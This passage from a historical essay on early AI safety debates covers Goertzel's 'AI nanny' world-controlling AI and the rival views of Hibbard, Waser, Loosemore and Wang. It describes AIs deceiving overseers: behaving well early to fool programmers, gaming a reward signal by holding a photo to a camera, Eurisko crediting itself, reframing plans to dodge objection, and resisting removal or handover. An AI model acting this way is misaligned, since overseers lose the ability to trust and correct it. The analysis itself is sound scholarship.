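| Access to worldwide surveillance, online and in the physical world | Somebody develops a dangerous technology in secret |
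| Control of robots and robot factories, and links to self-driving cars and building systems | The nanny sees a danger but cannot act |
| Explicit goals, and actions chosen rationally to achieve them | The nanny acts on impulses that nobody intended |
| Strong inhibition against changing its goals | It becomes selfish or turns against people |
| Strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence | A hard takeoff |
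| Duty to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Permanent rule and a permanent halt to progress |
| Duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity | People suffer and die while they wait |
| Duty to prevent technologies that threaten its other goals | A rival AI or a new weapon overthrows it |
| Strong inhibition against acts that a strong majority would oppose if they knew of them beforehand | The nanny imposes its plans on an unwilling public |
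| Openness to thoughtful people who think it has misread its goals | It faithfully carries out a mistake |

He called this a simplified sketch of a class of systems, and said a real nanny might lack some of these features.

The duty to relieve suffering and the inhibition against acts that most people would oppose resemble the moral restraints of machine ethics. The Andersons' EthEl, for example, weighs doing good and avoiding harm against a patient's autonomy. But EthEl takes account of the individual patient's wishes, whereas Goertzel's inhibition would apply only if a strong majority objected. Without such a majority, the nanny could override any one person's wishes.

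Most of the control system resembles Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI. In 2001, Yudkowsky wanted an AI with explicit goals that would keep those goals, accept correction and survive its own takeoff. Goertzel's solution to the takeoff was simpler: he gave the nanny a strong reason to avoid it. The surveillance, the robots and the time limit have more to do with government than with machine ethics or Friendly AI, since they amount to a police force and a fixed term of office.

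Goertzel put the inhibitions among the nanny's goals, which would give it a reason to obey them. Readers commenting on his dialogue with Muehlhauser questioned Muehlhauser's warning that a superhuman AGI would get around fixed rules. Muehlhauser explained that he meant rules in the machine's code but outside the goals it uses to choose its actions. If a machine's only goal is to end disease, a separate ban on self-improvement is just an obstacle. For the nanny, breaking the ban would itself be a failure to meet its goals.

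However, the nanny would also have to weigh this inhibition against its other goals, and Goertzel did not say how much each should count. If rapidly increasing its intelligence would let it cure a disease that kills a million people a year, its decision would depend on how much weight it gave the cure relative to the inhibition.

The limit on the nanny's intelligence is also loose. Goertzel wanted it to be only somewhat smarter than people, but suggested that the difference might be like that between humans and apes. To explain how it would recognise a dangerous invention, he asked readers to picture a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison is less reassuring when applied to the nanny's own mistakes, because people would have to notice them from the position of the chimps.

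Goertzel did not expect Omohundro's drives to cause trouble, because the nanny would have no competitors of similar strength. But the nanny would not need those drives to gain power, because its makers would already have put it in charge of the world's robots and told it to stop anything that threatened its position. The danger would be that it misused this power or failed to give it up.

### The sysop and the singleton

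In *LINK*, Althaus (2011) posted extracts from Goertzel's essay to LessWrong, where Tyler commented that people had already discussed something similar as a "sysop scenario". A sysop, or system operator, runs a shared computer. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky used the word for a Friendly superintelligence that would manage the physical world much as an operating system manages a computer. People could do as they liked with themselves and their property, but the sysop would not let them harm anyone who had not consented.

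Suppose someone wants to make a lethal virus. In the sysop scenario, the equipment would simply not work for that purpose. Goertzel's nanny would have to notice a suspicious order for laboratory supplies and send a robot to the house. More importantly, the sysop is a possible result of solving Friendly AI, so it needs no cap on its intelligence and no end date, while the nanny is meant to help people survive until they solve it.

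Bostrom's term "singleton" is broader, covering any world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level, whether that agency is a world government, a dictator or an AI. The term doesn't specify the agency's goals. Under the orthogonality thesis, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), an AI able to rule the world could have almost any goal. The sysop and the nanny would both be singletons, but Goertzel's 2011 version of the nanny would be temporary.

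### Whether a nanny is easier to build than Friendly AI

Muehlhauser and Salamon thought Goertzel had underestimated the difficulty of building an AI nanny. In their 2012 paper on the intelligence explosion, they suggested that the nanny might be "FAI-complete", meaning that its builders might have to solve all the problems of building Friendly AI. GreaterWrong's encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI* describes their objection as covering "most, if not all" of those problems. Muehlhauser later added that such a nanny would really be a Friendly AI, even if Goertzel's plain-English description made it sound like something less. A reader replied that the skills needed to build a nanny might be enough to build a Friendly AI, but that this would not make the nanny itself one.

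Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong participant, thought the nanny might be even harder to build than a Friendly AI. He reasoned that the usual arguments about Friendly AI applied to the nanny about as strongly, and that its builders would also have to make it carry out a particular plan.

The nanny's duty to prevent threatening technologies illustrates these critics' point. Encryption could hide a weapons project from its surveillance, and somebody could use an ordinary computer to develop a rival AI. The nanny could ban both, along with much of biology, if it read its duty broadly, but a narrow reading might let a dangerous laboratory carry on. To decide what to ban, it would need to understand how much people value privacy and knowledge and what risks they would accept to keep them, which Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would also need to understand.

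This understanding would still be necessary even with the inhibition against unpopular acts. The LessWrong participant jimrandomh pointed out that people's objections often depend on how someone presents a plan. Most people would oppose putting sedatives in the water supply, for example, but the nanny could describe the plan as a public health programme or divide it into a dozen steps that each looked innocent. Some plans might also be too complex for people to understand, and after fifty good years people might trust the nanny too much to object to anything.

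Openness to correction causes a similar difficulty. The nanny should listen to someone who has found a real mistake and ignore someone who wants to corrupt it, but jimrandomh thought the two would be very hard to tell apart. He suggested that the nanny might take advice only from a trustworthy group of exceptionally good thinkers. Somebody would have to choose them, and they would have to stay sane and keep their values as they aged.

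Goertzel's best reply was that the nanny's task is bounded. A Friendly AI has to keep its goals while it repeatedly rewrites itself and becomes far more intelligent than its makers. Goertzel thought this posed philosophical problems as well as engineering ones, and that some uncertainty about such a mind was almost surely unavoidable. The nanny would mostly not modify itself, so he considered building it "merely" a very large and difficult project in science and engineering. He thought people could do it in a couple of decades if they tried hard enough, and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. He expected it to be easier with a design such as OpenCog, which has explicit goals, than with a close copy of a human brain that its makers only partly understood.

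Limiting the nanny's self-modification answers half of the objection. Yudkowsky had separated the problem of what a Friendly AI should decide from the problem of keeping it wanting to decide well. A nanny that seldom changes itself makes the second problem much easier, but its builders still have to give it the right goals, and they have less room for mistakes because they are putting it in charge of the world immediately. As jimrandomh noted, its values could also drift without any self-modification, because the world would change. For instance, a rule about "involuntary death" written in 2011 might be unclear once people could copy their minds into computers.

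Goertzel's confidence that the nanny would keep its goals is also hard to reconcile with his other views. When critics suggested that the nanny might become a selfish dictator, he told them not to anthropomorphize. He said power corrupts people because of human psychology, and an AI designed to pursue certain goals would have no automatic inclination to change them. Muehlhauser could have made the same argument. Yet when Goertzel argued with Muehlhauser the following year, he claimed that a superintelligence given a silly goal would very likely adopt a different one once it was connected to the real world. He could reply that the nanny would be less intelligent than a superintelligence and would have a special inhibition, but then much of its safety would depend on that inhibition.

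Goertzel admitted he had no perfect solution to the problem of misread goals, and that the nanny might even misread its instruction to be open-minded. He wanted its builders to learn how it behaved before they gave it much power. But he thought the right question was whether the nanny would be safer than the alternatives.

Invented numbers can illustrate this comparison. If the world without a nanny has a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, its chance of surviving 200 years is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A working nanny that reduced the yearly risk to 0.1% would raise that chance to about 82%. On these figures, people should launch the nanny even if it had only a 20% chance of working and would otherwise destroy them, since 20% of 82% is a little over 16%. But this result depends heavily on assuming that the danger would last 200 years. If someone could solve Friendly AI in 30 years without the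 nanny, the world would have a 74% chance of surviving until then, and the same gamble would be reckless.

### Whether the nanny would arrive in time

Chalmers raised another difficulty in his reply to the commentaries on his article. A nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, because it needs everything the ordinary AI needs and a great deal more. He expected someone else to build an ordinary AI at the next level of intelligence before the nanny was finished, which would make the nanny obsolete.

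How much this matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If each level takes ten years and the extra features take three, the nanny has seven years to establish itself before a smarter rival appears. If each level takes one year, the nanny is three levels behind by the time it is ready. Self-improvement would tend to shorten the time between levels, so the nanny would be most likely to arrive late if takeoff is fast, which is when people would need it most.

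Goertzel's comparison with a room full of chimps does not answer this objection, because he assumes that the nanny is already smarter than everyone it has to supervise. He could reply that an AI that controlled the world's robots and cameras might defeat a somewhat smarter rival that controlled neither. But installing them would also take time, and the rival could act before the work was finished.

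Chalmers suggested that a worldwide project with far more resources than any other might win the race. He doubted that governments could coordinate well enough, and warned that a single breakaway project might lead to a worse outcome than if nobody had tried to build a nanny. He still thought the idea deserved serious consideration.

Oscar Cunningham, a LessWrong participant, thought that anyone who controlled so many robots and building systems could do a lot of good with only mildly intelligent software. This suggests a more modest version, in which people make the decisions and use narrow AI to watch for dangerous laboratories. It would be easier to build and turn off, but it would work badly against an opponent much smarter than its operators.

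### Who would install it, and whether it would leave

Goertzel accepted that a nanny with worldwide powers would require something like a world government, and saw two ways this could happen. The most powerful governments might cooperate more closely than they did in 2011, which he thought would be easier once their leaders understood the risks. Otherwise, a single group might install the nanny "without asking everybody else's permission".

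This second route fits poorly with the nanny's own rules. The nanny would be strongly inhibited from doing anything most people would oppose if they knew about it, but the inhibition would begin only once the nanny was running. If most people did not want a nanny, a group that held itself to the same standard would never install one.

Critics also asked Goertzel how anyone could trust the builders not to add a secret command that made the nanny obey them alone. He answered that people who suspected this would probably capture the developers and torture them until they revealed the password, so the developers had a good reason not to try. This is a poor deterrent, because anyone who had the password would also have an army of robots for protection. His better answer was that an open, international and democratic project would let many people inspect the code, making it harder for any one group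 to hide a command in it.

One reader of the essay objected that "dreams of superhuman patriarchs legitimate the existing structures of oppression". Goertzel agreed that the nanny was odious, but said government was odious too, and asked his critics for a less odious alternative that was at least moderately realistic. His comparison omits that people can vote out or overthrow a government, and that officials can refuse its orders. The nanny would need no officials, and its duty to protect its position could lead it to prevent any technology that might help people remove it. Goertzel's only answer was "Oops" when he imagined someone discovering a fatal flaw soon after the launch.

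That leaves the time limit as the main protection against permanent rule. Richard Kennaway, a LessWrong participant, observed that temporary measures tend to last. Robert Peel introduced Britain's present income tax temporarily in 1842, and Parliament still renews it each year when it expires. Goertzel had already suggested a similar renewal for the nanny, which people could restart for another couple of centuries if nobody knew how to launch a good singularity after 200 years.

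The nanny's instructions also conflict over the handover, because it must give control to a more intelligent AI but is supposed to prevent that kind of technology. As jimrandomh pointed out, somebody would have to do the research and build prototypes first. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, suggested that the nanny would probably forbid only unauthorised or unsupervised work. This would solve the immediate problem, but it would let the nanny decide who could design its successor.

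The nanny's duty to hand over control could also conflict with its inhibition against doing what a strong majority opposed. By the final year, people might have lived for generations without disease or poverty, and most might not want the nanny to leave. Goertzel did not say which rule should prevail. Handing over control would put everyone under a more powerful AI against most people's wishes, but deferring to the majority could let a nanny that was good at influencing people stay forever.

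The length of the nanny's term is unclear. Goertzel's list tells it to cede control within 200 years, which seems to allow it to hand over sooner. But when someone asked what would happen if people solved Friendly AI after 20 years, he agreed that they would have to wait another 180. He thought this was not a great hardship, since the nanny would keep them alive and comfortable. Tying the handover to evidence of a safe successor would make more sense than fixing a date, but somebody would have to judge the evidence, and the nanny would be the most capable judge available.

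### The nanny and open development

Goertzel's interest in the nanny is surprising because he supported open AGI development, and the nanny would throttle AGI development more thoroughly than any government could. A few months after the essay, he and Pitt published a paper denying that people had to choose between "throttling AGI development" and plunging recklessly into the unknown.

He could reconcile these positions by supporting open development of the nanny and control after its launch. Open work would help people find flaws and secret commands before the launch. But it would also show everyone how to build a mildly superhuman AI, and a careless or hostile group could copy the design without the inhibitions. The nanny would have to find every such copy. After the launch, it could not let people experiment freely with AGI, so the open community that built it would have to stop much of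 its work.

Goertzel's distrust of elites is harder to reconcile with the nanny. No matter how many people helped to build it, a nanny would concentrate power at least as much as the isolated project he attacked in his review of Bostrom. Goertzel evidently felt this tension, since he wrote that a large part of his personality rebelled against the idea.

### Later treatment

The proposal changed a little as others repeated it. Goertzel's nanny would avoid acts that most people would oppose if they knew about them in advance, so it would only have to predict how people would react to one more piece of information. GreaterWrong's version would be reluctant to act against "humanity's extrapolated desires", which brings it much closer to CEV and makes it harder to build. In that version, the nanny could also either leave when certain conditions are met or stay permanently.

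Later writers on AI safety used the name for a class of systems that control the world without improving themselves and prevent anyone from creating dangerous AI. They treated these as one way of using a single AI to block all others. The alternatives they considered were banning AGI, having many AIs police one another, and making people part of the AI. Goertzel and Pitt's community of AGIs is an example of AIs policing one another, so Goertzel had contributed to two of the four approaches.

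Sotala and Yampolskiy cited Goertzel's 2012 paper in their survey (also posted on Yampolskiy's blog; Yampolskiy 2015), but they did not include the nanny among the most promising proposals. For the medium term, they preferred regulation, merging people with machines, confining AGIs, building "Oracle" AIs that only answer questions, and giving AGIs motivational weaknesses that make them easier to control. For the long term, they favoured AIs that learn human values and AIs with human-like designs. Some of these proposals overlap with the nanny, since Goertzel also wanted to regulate research and limit what his AI would try to do. But confinement and Oracle AI keep a powerful system away from the outside world, while the nanny would have to control much of it.

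## Other AGI builders on machine morality

Goertzel proposed the AI nanny because he doubted that anyone would soon know how to keep a superhuman AI friendly. Others in and around the AGI community thought the difficulty was something else, and one thought the Singularity Institute had largely invented the problem.

### Machines that value human happiness

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted machines to love people. In 2001 he suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, with human happiness as a reward and unhappiness as a punishment.

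Hibbard (2005) submitted a revised version, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, to a symposium on machine ethics that the AI association AAAI ran that year. He argued that societies have moved toward equal rights partly because people are roughly equal in intelligence, and that superintelligent machines would end this equality. A person can know only about 200 others well, but a machine might know everybody and use that knowledge to manipulate politics. He also argued that people can choose a machine's motives, even though they can't change the ones evolution gave them.

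Hibbard thought of a mind as a set of reinforcement learning processes, which learn to repeat whatever has brought them reward. His machines would be rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction with life, so their choices would depend heavily on how steeply they discounted the future. Suppose a machine can give someone an amusement worth 5 points of happiness now or an education worth 10 points in ten years. If each year of delay halves a reward's value, the education counts for about 0.01 and the machine chooses the amusement. If each year takes off only 1%, the education counts for about 9 and the machine chooses it instead. Hibbard also wanted machines to add to their own computing power only when they predicted that this would make people happier.

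Hibbard's machine would divide its efforts among people by a principle from Rawls, helping the least happy first. He saw that it might kill people it could not make happy, so he wanted it to keep counting the dead, at the lowest possible score. He also saw that one inconsolable person might distort everything the machine did, but his rule about the dead causes the same problem. Once anybody has died, the lowest score is the same in every possible future, so the machine has no reason to prefer one future to another. It could break such ties by comparing the next least happy person, and so on, though Hibbard did not say this.

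Hibbard expected democratic politics to settle such questions. Since lobbyists tend to decide whatever voters ignore, his main proposal was a public movement, like those for consumer safety and the environment, to demand regulation of machines' motives. Governments would fund approved research to help it outpace outlaw projects, and would extend the rules by treaty. He opposed a ban, partly because regulated superintelligent machines would be good at finding outlaw technology, a task Goertzel later assigned to his proposed "AI Nanny". An intelligence explosion might leave voters no time to act, but Hibbard was somewhat reassured that a machine would have to learn about the human world by living in it, which would be slow and hard to hide.

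### The smiling faces

Regulators can require a machine to have a particular motive only if someone knows how to build that motive. In a June 2006 email to Hibbard, Yudkowsky wrote that Hibbard seemed to think that Friendly AI was relatively easy in theory and that the main issue was political. Yudkowsky believed Hibbard's machine would destroy the world by filling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

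Yudkowsky explained why in *Magical Categories* with a story he had never managed to trace to its source. In the story, Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest. The network then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

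Examples alone don't determine which distinction a machine will learn. Four black-or-white pixels can form 16 images, and there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort those images into smiles and everything else. If a teacher labels ten of the images, 64 ways of sorting the other six still fit the labels. The images in Yudkowsky's example are 256 pixels on a side, and there are 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ ways to sort them. Which one a machine learns depends on its built-in bias toward some patterns over others, which may not match what its teachers had in mind.

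Hibbard's machine would do its early learning while it was weak and could get smiles only by pleasing people. Its makers could not show it a molecular smiley face and say "no", because they could not make one. Once the machine could make them itself, the vast number of new smiles would far outweigh its makers' frowns. Yudkowsky thought even a perfect definition of a human smile would fail, since the machine could fix people's faces in permanent smiles and start making copies. One of his readers added that a machine that understood its position would behave well at first mainly to fool its programmers, because the few smiles it earned from them would be trivial compared with those it could make later.

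Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because his AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet could not tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one kind of neural network. Yudkowsky replied that the problem affected learning from labelled examples in general, and that even a network the size of a galaxy could have made the army's mistake. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote, so it does not check the code and hand it back when the result would disappoint the programmers. In a later message that Yudkowsky quoted, Hibbard said that a few systems that fail trivially do not demonstrate a general problem.

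Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person, but that ability doesn't determine which one it would value.

Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against Hibbard's 2001 plan, and Hibbard protested that he had moved beyond it. In his 2004 version, the machine would keep relearning what people and happiness are, guided by the agreement of those it currently recognised as human. This would help it with new cases, but those it already recognised as human would decide who else counted. If the machine once mistook an agreeable doll for a person, the doll's agreement could help other dolls count as people too. Yudkowsky's own example was a machine that mass-produces things it takes for programmers, all of which declare that hydrogen atoms are happiness.

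Yudkowsky admitted that for some years he had judged how stupid a machine was by how far it strayed from what he wanted. He also told Hibbard that he no longer held the views in *Creating Friendly AI*, and that it was fair to cite it as an example of what not to do.

### Self-delusion and manipulation

Hibbard later studied such failures mathematically. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) credited Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of warnings about these failures and listed both MIRI and his university as affiliations.

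Hibbard explained why designers could not write down every safeguard. A self-driving car's model of the world is a small part of its passengers' model, so engineers can foresee that it will meet cyclists and tell it to wait for them. He contrasted the car with the AI of an imaginary company, Omniscience, which talks to everyone and learns a model of society too complex for any person to follow. The chief executive cannot guide it, so he tells it to maximise profits. The AI then breaks the law whenever it can escape the penalty.

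Two of the failures Hibbard analysed bear directly on his early proposals. One is self-delusion, in which an AI tampers with the signal meant to measure its performance. For example, an AI that scores itself by the smiles its camera records could hold a photograph in front of the lens. Hibbard's remedy was a "model-based" utility function, which scores the state of the world as represented in the AI's learned model, not the signal. The model would include the photograph and people no happier than before, so the AI would gain nothing from the trick.

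The other failure is to change people until they are easy to please, which Goertzel's CAV also risks. Suppose people today would give 7 points to a free but troubled world and 1 point to a world where everybody is wired to a pleasure machine. People already wired up would give the second world 10. If the AI scores each world by the opinions of those who would live in it, it will wire everybody up. Hibbard wanted the utility function to score the world at one time by the opinions of people at another. If the AI scores both worlds by the opinions of people today, it will choose the free world, which gets 7 points to the other's 1.

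This improves on hard-wired smiles, but the AI still has to identify what people value. Hibbard thought no set of rules could describe this, so he wanted the AI to learn it statistically. But an AI that learns from examples may misjudge a case unlike any of them. Hibbard recognised that proving an AI ethical would be difficult and proposed estimating the probability of failure and minimising it.

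He called his design "collectivist and intrusive" and said it went against his somewhat libertarian instincts. He accepted it because he thought competition among powerful AIs might be dangerous to people.

### Cooperation as a product of intelligence

Mark Waser, of the Digital Wisdom Institute, thought a single powerful AI was the greater danger. In *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (Waser, 2008), he argued that intelligent beings have good reason to cooperate, and that this could provide an ethics for both people and machines. He was partly answering Omohundro's warning that AIs would pursue resources as human sociopaths do. Waser offered humans as a counterexample, because anyone with enough foresight can see that taking things without asking works only until others band together against the taker.

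Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman asked what would happen if the AI were too powerful for the villagers to threaten. Waser answered in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (2014) that many diverse minds do better than one immense mind, so sociability would eventually be the stronger drive even in an AI that nobody could threaten.

Hall had also expected intelligence to improve morals. Waser's version has the same weakness as Hall's argument from trade, because an AI could build itself partners more useful than people.

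Yudkowsky's general reply to optimists was the orthogonality thesis. In a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) responded to, Yudkowsky wrote that "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the view that anyone who truly recognises what is right will have some motive to do it. Caplan found the wording full of jargon but agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. Waser could accept this too, since his case depends on cooperation being useful whatever an AI's goals are.

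Waser conceded that a badly designed AI could be sociopathic for long enough to cause trouble before it learned better. He therefore wanted to give AIs moral emotions, like guilt and shame, that they could not remove. These emotions would restrain selfishness and make cooperative social life possible, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt regards as the purpose of morality.

Waser cited Eurisko as evidence, a program by Douglas Lenat that invented its own rules of thumb and scored them. One rule scored 999, nearly the highest score possible, by listing itself as a discoverer of every valuable idea. Another rule was to delete all machine-made rules because they were terrible, and Eurisko luckily deleted that one among the first. Lenat dealt with the cheating by protecting a small part of the code from changes by the rest of the program. This illustrates well why self-modifying systems need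 a protected core, but Eurisko was not capable enough to look for a way around the protection. Yudkowsky had written in 2001 that sealing off an AI's goals would not work in the long term.

Waser also hoped to measure how moral an action is by adding up its effects on other individuals' pursuit of aims that nearly everyone shares, such as survival, self-improvement, community and reproduction. The Andersons' EthEl scored actions on its three duties in a similar way, but Waser counted machines among the individuals. He considered it selfish to put humanity first, and thought doing so would increase the danger to us.

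This could harm people if machines multiply, because a million copies of an AI that wanted a town's land might outweigh the townspeople in any sum of this kind. Waser proposed an unbreakable rule that no AI should want to be without equals, but the rule limits only how powerful one AI becomes, not how many AIs there are.

### The maverick nanny

Richard Loosemore, of Wells College, did not doubt that AI could become superintelligent. He and Goertzel had written a chapter arguing that an intelligence explosion was probable. What he rejected was a kind of story in which an AI sets out to make people happy and does something monstrous. Gary Marcus had imagined one that puts everybody on an intravenous dopamine drip, and Muehlhauser one that rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, took Hibbard's side over the smiling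 faces and extended his objection to all such stories. One can set out his argument in six steps:

1. The AI is so intelligent that nobody can stop it.
2. Its programmers tell it to make people happy, and it concludes that it should force everyone onto a dopamine drip.
3. The programmers protest that they meant nothing of the kind.
4. An AI this intelligent knows that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be mistaken and it has to cut its searches short.
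5. An intelligent system that knows this will reconsider a conclusion when the evidence against it is overwhelming.
6. An AI that goes ahead anyway must therefore treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they are not.

Loosemore called the assumption in the last step the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thought that no coherent mind could hold it, let alone a superintelligence, and that the stories therefore contradict themselves.

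The usual reply is that the fifth step applies to beliefs, and the AI need not have a false belief. The programmers' protest is excellent evidence of what they meant, but if their code rewards dopamine, the AI can agree that they meant something else and carry on, because it has made no mistake by its own standard. In Hall's terms, step 4 concerns only the world model, while the fault is in the utility function.

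This reply defeats the argument as Loosemore stated it. But he has a point about an AI that gets its goal by interpreting an English sentence. If it reads "make people happy" so badly, it will probably misread much else, including what it needs to understand to defeat us. Critics said he had simply redefined superintelligence to exclude anything that would make this mistake. Loosemore answered that the charge fails if there are substantive grounds for distinguishing two kinds of system.

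His more practical suggestion was "checking code", a separate part of the program that compares the AI's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this kind of check an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do so by rewiring their brains. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore asked why the AI had not checked with the programmers first. He accused Yudkowsky of quietly putting efficiency above every other directive, and said designers could easily put it near the bottom of the list.

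The accusation is partly fair, because an AI that must ask permission before it acts is different from one that maximises approval. A requirement to ask first would prevent the rewiring if it worked. But the designers would still have to define what counts as acting and as an honest description of a plan, build the check in, and make sure the AI kept it. Once Loosemore relies on the check, he is relying on the designers to protect us, not on the AI's intelligence alone.

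Loosemore also argued that the stories assume an old-fashioned design, in which an AI reasons logically from explicit goals. He preferred "swarm relaxation", in which a huge number of small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can, so no single misstated goal could take over. He pointed out that no logical AI had human ability, while about seven billion people were working examples of swarm relaxation. This comparison supports his design as a route to intelligence, but it is weaker evidence of safety. The constraints in a human brain include sympathy and shame, and a machine would have these only if its makers built them in or it acquired them through its upbringing.

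Richard Loosemore predicted that a badly designed logical AI would notice its own contradiction and rebuild itself as a safe swarm. But an AI that judges a redesign by its present goals could correct its faulty reasoning and still plan to make people happy by giving them dopamine.

*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, which credits Loosemore with coining "dumb superintelligence", accepts that understanding people doesn't make an AI want what they want. It suggests that developers could still use that understanding by pausing an AI's training once it had a reasonable concept of human flourishing, and making that concept its goal before the AI became dangerous. But according to If Anyone Builds It's *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, nobody knows how to grow an AI that robustly pursues a particular one of its concepts.

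### Education before goals

Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, thought the discussion paid too much attention to an AI's initial goals. He and Muehlhauser argued about this by correspondence over two weeks in April 2012 in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012).

Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. An intelligent system in this sense derives new goals from old ones using its beliefs, which are often incomplete or wrong, so the new goals need not follow logically from the old. For example, a robot that starts with the goal of keeping a garden healthy might learn that the gardener usually gives praise when the plants are healthy, and begin to seek praise. It might eventually put in plastic flowers because the gardener admires them.

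Wang concluded that designers cannot make an AGI safe in advance, just as parents cannot ensure before birth that a child will never become a criminal. Designers can implant any goals they like, but experience may produce very different ones. He thought intelligence itself was morally neutral, and that safety would come mainly from controlling an AGI's experience, especially in its early years. People would learn how to do this by raising "baby AGIs". Even a good education would not guarantee safety, since a well-meaning system can do harm through ignorance. Designers could guarantee safety by fixing the system's goals, knowledge and resources, but the result would be an ordinary computer rather than an AGI.

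Muehlhauser agreed that an AGI's intermediate goals would change with experience, but he expected an advanced AGI to protect its final goals, for much the same reason as in Hall's algebra. He thought a superintelligence whose only final goal was to play through *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes would very probably do it, even if its methods were unpredictable.

But an AGI may have good reason to keep its goals and still fail to keep them. The robot in the garden never weighed its old goal against the new one. Muehlhauser would need to show that an AGI would notice such a change in time to prevent it. On Wang's account, though, education has the same problem, because later experience can wear away what teachers have taught as well as the goals that designers implant.

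They also disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Muehlhauser wanted more work on safety and slower work on capabilities. Wang replied that nobody can make an AGI safe without knowing how to build one, and that nobody had the evidence to justify asking other researchers to slow down. When Wang said that safety required more research on all related topics, Muehlhauser asked whether this included research on making bird flu deadlier.

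One reader used Wang's comparison with children to argue against him, writing that people are bad at raising children and that a machine would lack the drives and physical limits that make most humans predictable. If Wang was right, the reader argued, that was a reason to stop funding research on AGI capabilities. Another reader pointed out that most children turn out to be average people, not James Bond villains. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. This question is difficult for Wang because his plan depends on people learning from their mistakes with early systems, which they could do only while those systems were still weak.

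### Two questions

Hugo de Garis, Goertzel's friend who welcomed the idea of machine successors, was less hopeful than any of them that machines would care about us. According to Waser, de Garis claimed in a 2005 book that advanced intelligences may have no more regard for us than we have for a mosquito. On this view, nobody can count on making them friendly. The comparison is strong against Waser's argument, because people gain almost nothing by cooperating with mosquitoes, but weaker against Hibbard's, because mosquitoes had no part in designing human motives.

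The five therefore gave different answers to two questions that people often treat as one:

| | Does intelligence favour morality? | Can designers fix an AI's motives? |
|---|---|---|
| Hibbard | No. It brings power, and motives are separate | Yes, and the public must see that they choose good ones |
| Waser | Yes, eventually, because cooperation works better | Yes, with moral emotions that the AI cannot remove |
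| Loosemore | Partly. It rules out absurd readings of a benevolent goal | Yes, with many weak constraints and a check on the programmers' intentions |
| Wang | No. It is morally neutral | Only at the start, since experience changes them |
| De Garis | No. It may leave us beneath notice | Not reliably |

Yudkowsky would have answered both questions much as Hibbard did. They disagreed about how precisely designers must specify a motive before making it permanent, and whether a machine's intelligence would make up for what the designers left out.

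## What machine ethics and Friendly AI took from these authors

Hall and Goertzel read about both machine ethics and superhuman AI, but they were intermediaries between the two fields only if they brought ideas from one to people in the other, who then believed or built something different because of them. Publications and citations are partial evidence of this. They show that people in a field had noticed Hall or Goertzel, but not always that those people had used their work.

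### What they read

The bibliography of Hall's 2000 essay includes work from both literatures. It lists James Gips's "Towards the Ethical Robot" and Umar Khan's paper on the ethics of learning systems, both from the 1995 book *Android Epistemology*, and a paper on artificial moral agents by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser that was not yet in print. It also lists Vinge's paper on the singularity, a book by Moravec and an early article by the mathematician I. J. Good, who first described an intelligence explosion.

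Hall drew more on the futurists than on the machine ethics researchers. In the essay he discusses Moravec's suggestion that corporations will turn into robots. He also discusses a rule that Vinge attributed to Good, that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. (Nobody could find the rule in Good's writings, so Hall suggested crediting Vinge.) He lists papers by Gips, Khan and Allen's group but does not discuss their arguments, and he wrote that there had been "virtually no research in machine ethics at all".

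Goertzel made more use of what he read. His plan with Pitt built on Yudkowsky's work and on Wallach and Allen's, so it brought together ideas from Friendly AI and machine ethics. To show that Goertzel and Pitt also carried ideas from one field to the other, we would need to find work in one field that took up the other's ideas from their plan.

### Hall's place in machine ethics

Machine ethicists gave Hall a prominent place. Anderson and Anderson put his "Ethics for Machines" third in their 2011 book, after chapters by the philosopher James Moor and by Susan Anderson. The chapter is almost certainly a reprint of Hall's 2000 essay, since it has the same title and opens with the same quotation from Asimov and the same memory of a first-grade book report. His newer chapter, on self-improving machines, is the 29th, in a part called "Visions for Machine Ethics", according to the contents list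 from the bookseller Fishpond.

These chapters are the best evidence for calling Hall an intermediary. They made the full case for superhuman machines with consciences to people who mostly worked on much simpler systems.

Hall's chapters in the 2011 book are weaker evidence that he changed the field. The Andersons were already publishing papers on their duty-based method in 2005, six years earlier. Hall's chapters are also not in the book's part on approaches, which contains the Andersons' method and a discussion of machines based on Kant's ethics. In their *Introduction* to that part, Anderson and Anderson (2011) call Gips's article "seminal". Hall had used the phrase "machine ethics" in 2000, but this doesn't show that the field got its name from him.

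Goertzel had no comparable place in machine ethics. Several of his essays on AI morality appeared in an online journal on his own website. The paper on stages of ethical development is in the proceedings of the Memphis conference, and "Nine Ways" is in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, where Bostrom had published his paper on existential risks. Futurists and AGI researchers would look in these places, but a machine ethicist might easily miss them.

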